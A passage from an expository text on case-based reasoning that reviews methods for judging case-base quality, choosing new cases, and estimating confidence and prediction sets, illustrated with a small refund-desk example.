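A better estimate has to use the recorded outcomes as well as the distances. In *Complexity Profiling for Informed Case-Base Editing* (2006), Massie, Craw and Wiratunga score each case by how mixed the outcomes are around it. A case scores 0 if all its neighbours share its outcome and 1 if none of them do. They rank the cases by this score to get a "complexity profile" of the case base, and use the average score to predict its error rate.

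On five of seven UCI datasets, the prediction was within 1.5 percentage points of the real error rate of a program that copies its single nearest case. For a breast cancer dataset, for example, the prediction was 34.4% and the real rate was 33.9%. The worst miss was on a set of lymphatic diagnoses, where the prediction was 24.2% and the real rate was 18.7%. For a made-up dataset of 100 cases with random outcomes, the profile correctly predicted that a program using those cases would do no better than chance.

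A score computed from the case base alone can predict accuracy quite well, at least under these conditions. The test problems came from the same pool as the stored cases, so the representativeness assumption held by design. Like leave-one-out testing, the profile can be unreliable if future problems differ from the stored cases or the right answers have changed.

Massie and colleagues refined the measure in *When Similar Problems Don't Have Similar Solutions* (2007) by taking distances into account. Their *friend:enemy ratio* compares how far a case is from its nearest neighbours with the same outcome (friends) and from its nearest neighbours with a different one (enemies). The calculation has three steps:

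1. Find the distance to the nearest friend, the average distance to the nearest two, and the average distance to the nearest three.
2. Average those three numbers, which gives extra weight to the closest friends.
3. Do the same for the enemies, and divide the friends' figure by the enemies' figure.

In the worked example, the friends' averages are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.18, with a mean of 0.14. The enemies' figure is 0.17, so the ratio is 0.83. A ratio near 1 suggests that the case is close to a boundary between outcomes. A ratio well above 1 suggests a recording error in the case, because the surrounding cases contradict it.

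Massie and colleagues used the ratio to decide which cases to delete. Their program first deletes each case whose ratio is above 1.25 and higher than its neighbours' ratios. It then lowers the threshold in steps of 0.1 and stops when leave-one-out accuracy falls. This gave higher accuracy than two older methods of removing bad cases on all 11 UCI datasets they tried. On the breast cancer data, accuracy rose from 67.1% to 75.8% after the program deleted a third of the cases. On two datasets, however, the original case base was more accurate than any edited version, and on three others the program did no better than the original.

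No single threshold suited every dataset. Accuracy on the breast cancer data kept improving until the threshold was down to 0.4, which removes many valid cases. On the lymphatic data, any smoothing of the boundary did harm. A developer therefore can't assume that a ratio of, say, 0.9 means the same thing in two systems.

The refund desk has only three denials, so the ratio has to use two friends and two enemies instead of three of each. It is then above 1 for days 27, 34 and 41 (1.03, 2.2 and 1.11) and below 1 for every other record. The vote gets the same three records wrong in leave-one-out testing, so the ratio correctly locates the refund limit. But all three records are valid. The program would delete the denial at day 34 and keep the change because leave-one-out accuracy would rise from 62.5% to 71%. The desk would then wrongly approve every return from day 31 to day 54. A case base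 this small exaggerates the problem, but it can arise wherever valid cases are scarce, because the ratio can't distinguish a rare case from a wrong one and the accuracy check uses the same scarce records.

### Testing the whole case base for regularity

All this assumes that outcomes fall into categories. When the answer is a number, two solutions are rarely identical, so a developer needs to know whether similar problems have close solutions. Premraj and Shepperd tested this in *Assessing Case Base Quality*, using records of 77 projects from a Canadian software house, with ten features each. The task was to predict how many hours of work a new project would take.

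They used Mantel's test, a method for comparing two tables of distances that is common in ecology and biology. One table holds the distance between every pair of projects by their features, and the other holds the distance by hours of work. The test measures the correlation between the tables, then shuffles one table many times and recalculates the correlation to see how often chance alone produces one as high. The shuffling is necessary because each project appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent and an ordinary significance test would give too many false positives.

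Premraj and Shepperd repeated the test on 30 random samples of 51 projects, converting distances to ranks to make the two tables comparable. The correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.37. In every sample, the real correlation was higher than all 4,999 shuffled ones, so the link between features and effort is very unlikely to be due to chance. But it was weak, since even at a correlation of 0.37, differences in features account for only about 14% of the variation in differences in effort.

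When the link between problems and solutions is weak, similar cases can have very different solutions. Two projects were both fairly close to the same target, but one differed from it by 21 hours of work and the other by 7,714. A case base can therefore pass the Mantel test convincingly and still contain close matches that give badly wrong answers. The test is more useful for ruling case bases out, because one with no detectable link between problems and solutions is a poor candidate for case-based reasoning.

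Because the test gives one result for the whole case base, it doesn't show which cases are at fault. Premraj and Shepperd therefore added a profile for each case, recording how good its solution was for other stored projects at various distances. The program could then skip a near case with a poor record and take the next one. Predictions improved, and were best with three neighbours and a moderate reliability standard. With a very strict standard, the program couldn't find any case to use.

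It is unclear how well this would carry over to new projects, because Premraj and Shepperd chose the best settings by comparing errors on the same test projects they used to report the improvement. For the profiles, they calculated each case's reliability as a correlation, first over all the other projects and then over only the five nearest, which are the ones it is likely to help with. One case went from 0.33 to −0.8, and another from 0.29 to 1. With only five data points, these changes may be mostly noise.

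### Asking for cases near a boundary

Scores and profiles describe the cases a system already has. A developer who can obtain new ones, for example by asking an expert, also needs to know which to add. In their 2005 paper, Massie and colleagues argue that the most useful cases lie close to the boundaries between outcomes. Their two algorithms use the local complexity measure to find those boundaries and choose places for new cases nearby. On five public datasets, adding the cases the algorithms found significantly improved accuracy.

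The refund desk's eight past decisions place the boundary somewhere between the approval at day 27 and the denial at day 34. Asking the manager about three cases chosen from that gap, at days 30, 32 and 31, would show that the limit is 30 days, because the manager would approve the first and deny the other two.

A boundary search works only if the boundary is roughly where the stored cases put it. Suppose the shop has already cut its limit to 14 days when the desk starts asking. The manager says "deny" for day 30 and again for day 28. Both answers fit the stored approval at day 27, so the desk concludes that the limit is 27 days. Although the manager's answers were correct, the desk still approves returns at day 21. It would have discovered its mistake by asking about a request it was already sure of, but a boundary search avoids such questions.

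Some methods, such as *EGAL*, ignore boundaries when choosing cases. *EGAL* builds case bases from text documents, and it selects documents for a person to label using only the density of the surrounding region and the variety each document would add. It could therefore find a dense region where every stored case agrees, which a boundary search would not target. But a document ranks highly only if there are others like it, so rare problems still get little attention.

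### Evolving difficult problems

Mülâyim and Arcos (2010), in *Predicting Dubiosity in CBR Systems*, invent possible future problems and search for ones that the system would answer with little confidence, which they call "dubious future problems". They do this before queries arrive and without starting from boundaries.

Their method needs three things from the system: a description of the features and their allowed values, a similarity measure, and a confidence measure that scores each answer. The search uses a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates over many generations by keeping the best, combining parts of them and making occasional random changes. Each candidate here is a made-up problem, and its score is

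Fitness = Confidence² × SimilarityFactor

where a lower score is better. Squaring the confidence means that a candidate the system is twice as sure about scores four times as badly. The similarity factor steers the search towards problems that are near stored cases but not almost identical to them, and away from dubious problems it has already found. Without that last part, the search could settle in one weak spot and keep rediscovering it.

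The search begins with an exploration stage, which looks for a varied set of dubious problems across the whole problem space. An exploitation stage then looks around each of them for others, to show how far the weak region extends.

Mülâyim and Arcos tried this on a dataset of 100 animals in seven classes, described by features such as hair, feathers and number of legs. They added rules to exclude impossible animals, such as one with both hair and feathers. Depending on the settings, exploration found between 6 and 29 dubious problems on average, and exploitation brought the total to between 108 and 243.

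These totals reflect the settings more than the case base. A larger population, more generations or a wider band of similarity generally produced more dubious problems. Mülâyim and Arcos report that a stricter definition of "confident" also has this effect, but their figures don't support this. In the two pairs of runs that differ only in that threshold, exploration found slightly more dubious problems under the looser definition (26 against 21, and 11 against 10), though differences this small could be due to chance.

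More importantly, they didn't check whether the system's answers to the dubious problems were wrong, or look for wrong answers among the problems that the search passed over. The method finds places where the confidence measure is low, so it can be no better than that measure. At the refund desk, it would find requests near the 30-day limit, where the vote splits, but never those at day 21, where the vote is unanimous.

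It would probably miss day 65 too, for a different reason. To avoid wasting effort on irrelevant problems, Mülâyim and Arcos prefer candidates whose similarity to some stored case is at least 0.93 to 0.95. On the desk's scale, that means staying within about 7 days of a past decision, and day 65 is 24 days from the nearest one. The preference is reasonable for someone repairing a case base, since most distant combinations of features will never occur. But it means a clean result doesn't rule out large holes in the case base.

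### Filling gaps before the problems arrive

A gap that doesn't matter now may matter later. A travel agency may have few cases about a town, which becomes a problem if a magazine recommends the town and customers start asking about it. Schack (2023), in *Case-Base Maintenance Beyond Case Deletion*, calls this *problem-distribution drift*, a change over time in the kinds of problems that come in. It weakens problem-distribution regularity, even though every stored case may still be correct.

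One of Schack's responses is to let the system create its own cases. The program adapts a stored case to a nearby problem and stores the result as a "ghost case", which it can adapt again to solve more distant problems. To test this, Schack made a gap in a dataset of houses, so that the stored cases no longer represented the test problems. The system then covered more of the test problems with ghost cases than without them, and the advantage grew with the size of the gap. Ghost cases helped on four of five datasets but did worse on the other, which rated cars.

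Most of these tests, however, counted a problem as solved if a stored case was within 5% of it on the similarity scale. Adding a ghost case therefore fills a hole whether or not its solution is right. The refund desk's chain of copied denials had the same problem, but ghost cases are added more deliberately. Schack says that ghost cases generally shouldn't be expected to increase competence, since they contain nothing that the system couldn't already work out by adapting its real cases.

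*Predictive case discovery* avoids this by requesting real solutions from outside the system, for example from an expert. The general plan is to divide the problem space into regions, predict which will be the most active, and ask for a case there. Schack's test version works as follows:

1. Sort the stored cases into clusters of similar problems, using a standard method called k-means.
2. Choose one of the clusters at random.
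3. Find the case at its centre.
4. Change one feature of that case, and request a solution to the resulting problem.

The centre of a cluster presumably reflects what people usually ask for, so a small variation on it is likely to come up soon.

Schack tested this on simulated journeys through random networks of 100 places, ten of which travellers visited especially often. The system solved 1,000 journeys in order and could request one extra case at each step. Schack measured how many links the system had to add to turn an old route into the new one. When travel habits stayed the same, requesting cases by cluster led to fewer added links than requesting them at random, and random requests led to fewer than none.

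Halfway through another run, Schack replaced the ten popular places with a different set. Costs then rose more steeply for the cluster method than for random requests. The cluster method had concentrated the extra cases around the old destinations, while random requests had spread them everywhere, including the newly popular places. As journeys from the new period came in, the clusters came to reflect the new destinations and costs fell again.

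This version of the method relies on the near future resembling the past, so it performs worst just after a sudden change. Schack suggests, but didn't test, a version that favours recently active clusters, which might do better on gradual trends. Random requests are wasteful when little is changing, but they help guard against sudden changes, so where such changes are expected, a system could reasonably use part of its request budget on them. The simulation also supplied every requested solution correctly and for free, whereas an expert would make some mistakes and charge for the work.

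In Schack's last scenario, each case expired after 100 steps, but the retrieval measure ignored age, as the refund desk's does. Costs fell at first as cases accumulated, then rose as more of the nearest matches were expired cases. The simulation tracked which cases had expired and added the cost of planning those routes again from scratch. The retrieval measure did not have that information, so it kept selecting expired cases even as newly requested ones arrived.

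## How confidence in a single answer is computed

Coverage models and accuracy tests describe a case base in advance. Once a query arrives, the system can also estimate how far to trust that one answer from which cases it retrieved, how similar they are to the query and whether they agree. William Cheetham, a researcher at General Electric, developed the best-known way of doing this. *Case-Based Reasoning with Confidence* (Cheetham, 2000) proposed computing a confidence value statistically from information the system already produces while solving the problem, so that users would know when to rely on the result.

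One of General Electric's practical uses for this was pricing houses, where a human appraisal took about four days. The company's patent *Method for estimating the value of real property* describes a program that searches about 600,000 properties for recent sales of comparable houses, adjusts their prices for differences such as an extra bathroom, and combines them into an estimate. The program then rates the estimate's reliability. In *Soft case-based reasoning*, Cheetham, Shiu and Weber (2006) report successful tests of PROFIT, a valuation program of this kind, on thousands of transactions, but they give no figures for how well its confidence values matched its errors.

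The number of comparable sales retrieved can be a misleading sign of reliability. If the search described in the patent finds fewer than about ten, the program can loosen its limits and accept less similar sales, which raises the count. The patent also suggests calculating the average similarity of the retrieved sales, which would fall in this case.

### From indicators to a confidence value

Cheetham's method learns from the system's own record which signs to trust. Gates, Kisby and Leake (2019), in *CBR Confidence as a Basis for Confidence in Black Box Systems*, set it out as follows:

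1. Choose a scale that converts error into confidence. In Cheetham's scale, an error below 5% is "good" and corresponds to a confidence between 0.75 and 1. An error of 5% to 10% is "questionable" (0.5 to 0.75), and anything larger is "poor" (below 0.5).
2. List some indicators, which are numbers available at retrieval that might predict whether the answer is right.
3. Use past answers to build a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the indicators that separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The standard algorithm, C4.5, puts the most informative questions at the top, so the indicators in those questions are the ones to keep.
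4. Run leave-one-out testing on the case base, and record the value of each indicator and the size of the error for each case.
5. For each indicator, fit a cubic curve to the errors, then simplify the curve to a few straight lines.
6. Combine those lines with the scale from step 1, so that each value of the indicator corresponds to a confidence.
7. For a new answer, look up the confidence for each indicator and take the average.

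Suppose a house-pricing program keeps two indicators, one of them the average similarity of the comparable sales. The fitted line runs from an error of 10% at a similarity of 0.70 to an error of 5% at 0.85. A new valuation with an average similarity of 0.80 therefore has an expected error of about 6.7%, which is a third of the way from 5% to 10%. The confidence is then a third of the way from 0.75 to 0.5, or about 0.67. If the other indicator gives a confidence of 0.81, the final confidence is 0.74.

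It would be easy to read 0.74 as a 74% chance that the valuation is right, but the method doesn't establish that. The number comes from a typical error and a scale that somebody chose. The fitted line also hides how much the errors vary. Two valuations with the same average similarity could be off by 1% and 12%, and the first indicator would give both of them 0.67. (Prediction sets, which can guarantee an error rate under certain conditions, take a different approach.)

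Averaging can also mask a low value. If one indicator gives 0.95 and another gives 0.25, the average is 0.60, which is only "questionable", although the second indicator points to an error well above 10%. The lowest value might be a better choice for a system meant to avoid bad mistakes.

### The refund desk's indicators

Gates and colleagues use five indicators, all based on the cases that support the chosen answer. (Cheetham also proposed negative indicators, which lower confidence as they rise.) The refund desk can compute all five from its three nearest records, with similarity again defined as 1 − (gap in days / 100).

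| Indicator | Day 65 (deny) | Day 31 (deny) | Day 21 (approve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the nearest record with the chosen answer | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Number of the three records with that answer | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Share of the three records with that answer | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Summed similarity of those records | 2.20 | 1.87 | 2.84 |
| Average similarity of those records | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

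The Day 21 answer, the only wrong one, ranks first or ties for first on every indicator. No weighting of these five numbers could rank it below both of the others unless the desk counted similarity and agreement against an answer.

The indicators disagree about the other two queries. Day 31 has much closer support than day 65, but day 65 has more agreement. That is a good reason to use more than one indicator, though five may be too many. With a fixed number of neighbours, for example, the count and the share contain the same information, so using both means counting that information twice.

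Learning from past answers doesn't correct the desk's confidence for day 21 either. The desk's answers are right or wrong, so the percentage scale doesn't apply, but leave-one-out testing still shows which kinds of vote are reliable. Of the eight votes, all four unanimous ones are correct, while three of the four that split 2 to 1 are wrong. A desk that learned from this would sensibly assign low confidence to its answer for day 31, but it would assign full confidence to its answer for day 21 because that vote is unanimous. The shop made all eight decisions under the old limit, so the desk could not have learned otherwise from them.

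The desk should also be careful about assuming that this perfect accuracy holds at day 65. In all four unanimous votes it tested, the three neighbours were within 17 days of the record being tested. The vote at day 65 is also unanimous, but the nearest neighbour is 24 days away, and the desk has never tested a unanimous vote among records that far off.

### Counting rival solutions

An earlier General Electric patent, *System and method for estimating a measure of confidence in a match* (Cuddihy and Cheetham, 1998), uses the outcomes around each stored case to decide how much confidence to place in a match with it. The program helps repair faulty machines, such as medical scanners, by comparing a new error log with old ones and suggesting the repairs that worked before. A scanner's log can run to hundreds of lines, most of them irrelevant.

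Cuddihy and Cheetham object to using plain similarity as confidence because it measures only how many features match, not whether those features help tell one fault from another. They also object to using the share of votes among the nearest cases, because it depends on how many cases vote. A strong majority can arise by chance when very few cases vote, and the share just reflects how common each fault is overall when too many do.

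In their example, a new case is very similar to a lone old case with solution Z, but cases with solution Y surround them both. Y is the more likely solution, even though the closest match has solution Z.

Their remedy is to build a separate confidence function for every stored case. The program starts at the case and works outwards through the others, from most to least similar, until it reaches one with the same solution. The confidence at that point is 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of different solutions found so far. As the program continues outwards, each new solution it meets raises *N* by one, and it marks another point there. It then joins the points with straight lines. Queries closer than the first point get the same confidence as that point, and beyond the last point the confidence falls linearly towards zero.

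For the refund record at day 20, the nearest other record is the approval at day 27. No denial is as close, so *N* is 1 and any query within 7 days gets a confidence of 1. The nearest denial is at day 34, so the confidence falls to 1/2 at a distance of 14 days. The record at day 34 has an approval 7 days before it and a denial 7 days after it, so its confidence never rises above 1/2, even for a query on day 34.

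| Query | Nearest record | Second nearest | Third nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 65 | Day 41, denied: 0.44 | Day 90, denied: 1.00 | Day 34, denied: 0.37 |
| Day 31 | Day 34, denied: 0.50 | Day 27, approved: 0.50 | Day 41, denied: 0.79 |
| Day 21 | Day 20, approved: 1.00 | Day 27, approved: 0.50 | Day 12, approved: 0.86 |

At day 31, the function gives the two closest records the same confidence, although one is a denial and the other is an approval. This fairly reflects how little can be concluded from the records about day 31. But the program reports the cases with the highest confidence, so it would list the record at day 41 first, ahead of the two closer ones.

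Day 65 gets full confidence from the record at day 90, 25 days away, as would any query within 49 days of that record. Confidence drops only when the function reaches a record with a different outcome, and the nearest approval to day 90 is 63 days away. An isolated record can therefore give full confidence over a wide region. Smyth and Keane's case types support lower confidence here, since day 90 was pivotal under the 8-day rule and had no neighbouring record to test it against.

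The formula also counts distinct solutions, not how many cases have each one. If 50 nearby cases agree and a single mislabelled one happens to be the closest, *N* is 2 and the confidence is 1/2. This is cautious, but it makes 1/*N* a poor estimate of the probability that the new case has the same solution, which is how Cuddihy and Cheetham interpret it. In one of their examples, a similarity of 0.75 corresponds to a "belief" of about 0.72. They don't describe any test of whether answers with that score are right 72% of the time.

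### Which spam can a user safely ignore?

Delany, Cunningham and two colleagues tested such measures on a case-based spam filter called ECUE. The filter compares each new email with stored ones and classifies it as spam only if all the nearest neighbours are spam. Users still had to check their spam folders for legitimate messages (false positives).

In *Generating Estimates of Classification Confidence for a Case-Based Spam Filter*, Delany, Cunningham and colleagues (2005) wanted to divide predicted spam into messages the filter was confident about, which the user could ignore, and the rest, which the user should check. They considered a confidence measure useful if it marked more than half of the predicted spam as confident and none of those messages were legitimate.

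They tried five measures. When the filter classifies a new email as spam, each measure treats stored spam as "like" neighbours and stored legitimate emails as "unlike" neighbours.

- The *average unlike-neighbour index* ranks all the stored emails by similarity to the new one and averages the positions of the first *k* unlike neighbours. If the first legitimate email is in fifth place, that is a better sign than if it is in second.
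- The *similarity ratio* divides the total similarity of the *k* nearest like neighbours by that of the *k* nearest unlike neighbours.
- The *similarity ratio within k* looks only at the *k* nearest emails of either kind. It divides the total similarity of the like ones by 1 plus the total similarity of the unlike ones.
- The *sum of similarities* adds up the similarity of the like neighbours among the *k* nearest.
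- The *average similarity* divides that sum by the number of like neighbours.

The last two are also among the five indicators in Gates and colleagues' version of Cheetham's method. The similarity ratio differs because it always uses the nearest opposing case, however far away that is. For the refund desk, the ratio with *k* = 1 is 1.23 for day 65, 1.14 for day 21 and 1.01 for day 31, so day 21 no longer ranks first. Day 21 still scores well above day 31, though, and ranks first again with *k* = 3.

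Delany and colleagues ran leave-one-out tests on five sets of emails, averaging about 700 messages each. For each measure, they looked for the number of neighbours (from 1 to 15) and the threshold that marked the most spam as confident without marking any legitimate messages. They did the same for the scores from two other kinds of spam filter: a naive Bayes classifier, which combines the evidence from each word as if the words were independent, and a support vector machine, which measures how far a message lies from a boundary between spam and legitimate mail.

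| Measure | Worst dataset | Best dataset | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average unlike-neighbour index | 23% | 76% | 51.8% |
| Similarity ratio | 16% | 84% | 49.0% |
| Similarity ratio within *k* | 21% | 91% | 54.8% |
| Sum of similarities | 21% | 91% | 53.4% |
| Average similarity | 20% | 91% | 49.8% |
| Naive Bayes score | 0% | 94% | 46.4% |
| Support vector machine score | 29% | 100% | 63.8% |
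| Any of the five neighbour measures | 55% | 94% | 79.1% |

The percentages are the share of predicted spam that a user could have ignored. No single measure reached 50% on more than three of the five datasets. Naive Bayes scored zero on two of the five because at least one legitimate message received the highest possible spam score, so no threshold could exclude it. Delany and colleagues suggest that raw scores do badly because these classifiers aren't strictly probabilistic. Naive Bayes, for instance, counts words that tend to occur together as separate evidence, which pushes the score to an extreme.

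The test was also very strict, since a single high-scoring mistake could give a measure a result of 0% even if it ranked nearly every message correctly. The results therefore show that raw scores are unsafe for deciding which messages people can skip, but the scores may still be useful for deciding which to check first.

The best threshold also varied widely between datasets. For the similarity ratio within *k*, which had the best average of the five measures, the best threshold ranged from 58 to 991 and the best number of neighbours from 1 to 14. A threshold that worked for one person's email in one period would not have worked on another dataset.

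### Combining the measures

The measures failed on different datasets, so Delany and colleagues tried combining them. Cheetham had already combined 12 indicators using a decision tree, but even this method had difficulty avoiding confident mistakes, so they looked for something simpler. Their best rule called a prediction confident if any one of the five measures exceeded its own threshold.

This raised the average to 79.1%, and the combination beat each of its five components on every dataset. It could hardly have done worse than they did, because each threshold already excluded every legitimate message in that dataset, so accepting a message that passed any of them could only add more spam. Delany and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are optimistic, because they set the thresholds on the same messages they used to calculate the figures.

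They then ran a fairer test on two people's email. The filter learned from the first 1,000 messages in each collection and classified the rest in the order they arrived. These totalled more than 10,000 messages, covering eight months for one person and six for the other. In each collection, the filter marked 85% of its spam predictions as confident. Ten of the messages it confidently classified as spam were legitimate. Three were from mailing lists, two were replies to web registrations, and five were important, including some work emails and a quotation for a hire car.

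The monthly figures imply that the filter made about 34 false positives in total. A user who checked only the messages without a confident mark would have read about 15% of the predicted spam and found 24 of the 34. Reading a random 15% would have turned up about five. The combined measure was therefore very good at showing users which messages to check, but it did not meet the original aim of keeping all legitimate messages out of the confident group.

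Even this result may be hard to repeat outside an experiment. Spam changes over time, so the filter recalculated its thresholds once a month and whenever a confident prediction turned out to be a false positive. The correct labels were always available in the experiment, but in practice users aren't meant to read the messages in the confident group, so they are likely to miss the false positives that should trigger a recalculation. Users could reduce this problem by checking a small random sample of those messages.

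In Delany and colleagues' filter, one good sign is enough for confidence. They also describe a stricter program, SIROCCO, which Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley built for problems in engineering ethics. SIROCCO has a set of rules about its own reasoning, and if any of them applies, it says that it can't help instead of giving an answer. This reduced its wrong answers but also removed a few right ones. Accepting an answer on one good sign is reasonable when most mistakes are a minor nuisance, but withholding it on one bad sign makes more sense when bad advice could do serious damage.

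### A second opinion on a neural network

Case-based confidence might also help with systems that don't use cases. A neural network usually gives no account of how it reached an answer, so Gates and colleagues paired one with a case-based system trained on the same data. Both systems solve each problem. The user gets the network's answer, and the case-based system is used only to estimate confidence in it.

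Their case-based system was very basic. It returned the solution of the single nearest case without adapting it, using feature weights that the researchers set by hand. They compared three ways of estimating confidence in the network:

- The *naive method* takes the confidence in the case-based answer, *c*, and the distance between the two systems' answers, *d*, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculates |*c* − *d*|.
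- The *fuzzy preference method* applies Cheetham's procedure to the network's errors, with *c* and *d* as the indicators.
- The *weighted average* also includes the case base's competence, *m*, and the network's overall accuracy, *a*.

Gates and colleagues point out that the naive method can give high confidence when it should be low. If the case-based system's confidence in its own answer is very low (*c* = 0.1) and the network's answer is very different (*d* = 0.9), the formula gives a confidence of 0.8. They kept the method as a simple baseline.

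To compare the methods, they ranked the test problems by confidence and by the network's actual error, then measured how well the rankings matched using Spearman's correlation. It is 1 if confidence always falls as error rises, 0 if confidence tends neither to rise nor to fall with error, and −1 if confidence always rises with error. The correlation ignores the confidence values themselves and measures only whether the right answers rank near the top, which is what matters when someone has time to check only a few.

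| Dataset | Cases | Network's accuracy | Case-based confidence alone | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Hardware | 209 | 23.7% | Almost no correlation | Weak to moderate |
| Student Performance | 649 | 97.6% | Almost no correlation | Weak to moderate |
| Airfoil | 1,503 | 9.4% | Almost no correlation | Very strong |
| SML | 4,137 | 70.2% | Very strong | Very strong |

Gates and colleagues expected case-based confidence to be a good predictor by itself and were surprised that it worked on only one dataset. They compared the confidence with the network's errors, not the case-based system's own, so the result doesn't show that Cheetham's method fails at its original task. The two sets of errors can differ, since a network may fail on a problem whose nearest case gives the right answer, or succeed on one with no close case. But the result does mean that good cases near a problem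 are generally weak evidence of how well a different system will handle it.

The fuzzy preference method did about as well as the weighted average on Airfoil and SML, and worse on the other two datasets. The naive method did poorly on every dataset except SML, where all three methods did only as well as case-based confidence alone.

The weighted average did best overall, but its formula suggests that most of the credit belongs elsewhere. With the weights that Gates and colleagues arrived at by trial and adjustment, it is

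confidence = (3 × (1 − *d*) + 0.25 × *c* + 1.5 × *m* + 3 × *a*) / 7.75

Competence and accuracy cannot change the ranking of problems in a test set, although together they carry more than half of the total weight. Each is a single number for the whole system, so every problem gets the same *m* and the same *a*, and all the scores rise or fall together. Gates and colleagues make this point when they leave both out of the fuzzy preference method. Since Spearman's correlation depends only on the ranking, the weights of 1.5 and 3 have no effect on the reported results.

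That leaves *d* and *c*, with weights of 3 and 0.25. Raising the case-based confidence from 0 to 1 changes the score only as much as reducing the distance between the answers by 1/12. Unless nearly all the distances are tiny, the ranking mostly reflects how much the two systems disagree. Gates and colleagues report that including *c* still improved the results, but they didn't test disagreement alone, which would have been the most informative comparison.

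Disagreement may also explain why the ranking was very good on Airfoil even though the network was right less than 10% of the time. If the nearest case usually gives roughly the right answer, its distance from the network's answer is roughly the size of the network's error. But then the case-based answer is the better one to use. Gates and colleagues designed the method for situations where the network is more accurate than the case-based system, and none of their datasets combined an accurate network with an inaccurate case-based system. On Student Performance, where the network was most accurate, the correlation was at best moderate. The ranking may also have been harder to get right there because the network made so few large errors.

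Comparing two systems helps least when both make the same mistake. A neural network trained on the refund desk's eight records would almost certainly approve a return at day 21, just as the vote does. The two answers would match, so *d* would be 0 and the confidence would be high. Although the systems reason differently, both learned from decisions made under the old limit.

Gates and colleagues also suggest showing the user the most similar case with the same answer and the most similar one with a different answer. For day 21, those would be the approval at day 20 and the denial at day 34. If the desk also displayed the date of each decision, a clerk who knew about the new limit could see that the approval was out of date.

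## Prediction sets with a guaranteed error rate

Confidence scores like Cheetham's help to rank answers, but they don't give an error rate. Another group of methods returns a *prediction set*, a list of candidate answers, and guarantees, under certain conditions, how often the list will contain the right one. This guarantee isn't enough by itself, because a system that handles refund requests could always include the right answer by returning both "approve" and "deny" every time. A useful method must also keep its sets small.

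Statisticians call the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer *coverage*. The coverage of a case base is unrelated, so *hit rate* is a safer name.

### Bounds learned from pairs of cases

Hüllermeier (2007), in *Credible Case-Based Inference Using Similarity Profiles*, turns the assumption that similar problems have similar solutions into something a program can learn. The method needs one similarity measure for problems and another for solutions, both running from 0 to 1. It works as follows:

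1. Divide the scale of problem similarity into *m* bands.
2. Put every pair of stored cases into the band that matches the similarity of their problems.
3. For each band, record the lowest similarity between the solutions of any pair in it.
4. When a query arrives, find its band with each stored case. That case then allows only solutions that are at least as similar to its own as the minimum for the band.
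5. Keep the solutions that every case allows. These form the *credible solution set*.

Suppose no two very similar houses in a case base differ in sale price by more than $20,000. A new house is very similar to one that sold for $300,000 and to another that sold for $330,000. The first sale allows prices from $280,000 to $320,000 and the second allows $310,000 to $350,000, so the credible set runs from $310,000 to $320,000. The case base may contain no house that sold for a price in that range.

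At the refund desk, two solutions are either the same or different, so their similarity is 1 or 0. Suppose the desk uses two bands, one for requests up to 5 days apart and one for requests further apart. Only two pairs of stored decisions are within 5 days of each other (days 3 and 8, and days 8 and 12), and the outcomes match in both pairs. A record within 5 days of a query therefore rules out the opposite outcome. In the other band, the approval at day 27 and the denial at day 34 disagree, so a record more than 5 days from a query doesn't rule out either outcome.

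| Query | Records within 5 days | Credible set | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 65 | None | Approve or deny | Deny |
| Day 31 | 34 denied, 27 approved | Empty | Deny |
| Day 21, limit now 14 days | 20 approved | Approve | Deny |

An empty set is certainly wrong, since every request has a correct answer. It means that every possible outcome would break the learned pattern. At day 31, either outcome would create the first disagreement between decisions within 5 days of each other. The set at day 65 contains every possible outcome because no record is close enough to rule any out. Hüllermeier takes large sets for most queries as a sign that the similarity measure is badly specified or that case-based reasoning doesn't suit the task.

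For a case base of *n* cases, Hüllermeier proves that

P(the set misses the correct solution) ≤ 2m / (1 + n)

The proof assumes that the stored cases and the query are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that each problem has a single correct solution. Each band's minimum comes from one pair of cases, so at most 2*m* cases determine the minimums for all *m* bands. Suppose the query were added to the case base with its correct solution. The prediction set could have missed that solution only if the query were then one of these cases. Under the assumptions, the query is no more likely than any other case to be one of them.

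With two bands and eight cases, the desk's bound is 4/9, so its sets could be wrong up to 44% of the time. A system with ten bands needs 399 cases to lower the bound to 5%. Using fewer bands also lowers the bound, but it makes the sets larger. The quality of the similarity measure doesn't affect the bound, but a poor measure makes the sets larger because it puts pairs with very different solutions into the high-similarity bands.

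The bound seems quite cautious in practice. In a test on artificial data with 25 cases and five bands, it guaranteed a hit rate of only 62%, but the actual rate was almost 90%. On 19 public datasets with numerical answers, hit rates ran from 92.5% to 100%, but many of the prediction sets were too wide to be of much use. On a breast tumour dataset, the average interval covered 88% of the range of answers.

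The intervals are this wide partly because a single unusual pair sets the minimum for its entire band. Hüllermeier tried ignoring the lowest 2% or 4% of pairs in each band. On a housing dataset, ignoring 2% cut the average interval from 61% of the range to 32%, while the hit rate fell from 100% to 85%. Ignoring 4% cut the average interval to 21% of the range and the hit rate to 78%. The narrower intervals are probably better for most users despite the lower hit rate, but the proof no longer applies to them. The replacement estimate of the hit rate assumes that errors are independent across the 20 nearest cases, which they generally aren't.

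### Conformal prediction with nearest neighbours

*Conformal prediction* lets the user choose the error rate first. The method asks how strange the query would look beside the stored cases if a particular answer were correct, and keeps every answer that would not look too strange. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, measure strangeness with a *nonconformity score*. Their version for nearest neighbours is

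score = distance to the nearest case with the same outcome / distance to the nearest case with a different outcome

This is the friend:enemy ratio with one friend and one enemy. To test a candidate outcome, the program takes these steps:

1. Add the query to the case base, with the candidate as its outcome.
2. Calculate the score of every case, including the query, against all the others.
3. Find the *p-value*, which is the share of cases, including the query, that score at least as high as the query.
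4. Keep the candidate if its p-value is greater than the chosen error rate.

For the request at day 21, the desk has to do this twice, once for each outcome.

| Decision | Score if day 21 is an approval | Score if day 21 is a denial |
|---|---|---|
| Day 3, approved | 5/31 = 0.16 | 5/18 = 0.28 |
| Day 8, approved | 4/26 = 0.15 | 4/13 = 0.31 |
| Day 12, approved | 4/22 = 0.18 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| Day 20, approved | 1/14 = 0.07 | 7/1 = 7.00 |
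| Day 27, approved | 6/7 = 0.86 | 7/6 = 1.17 |
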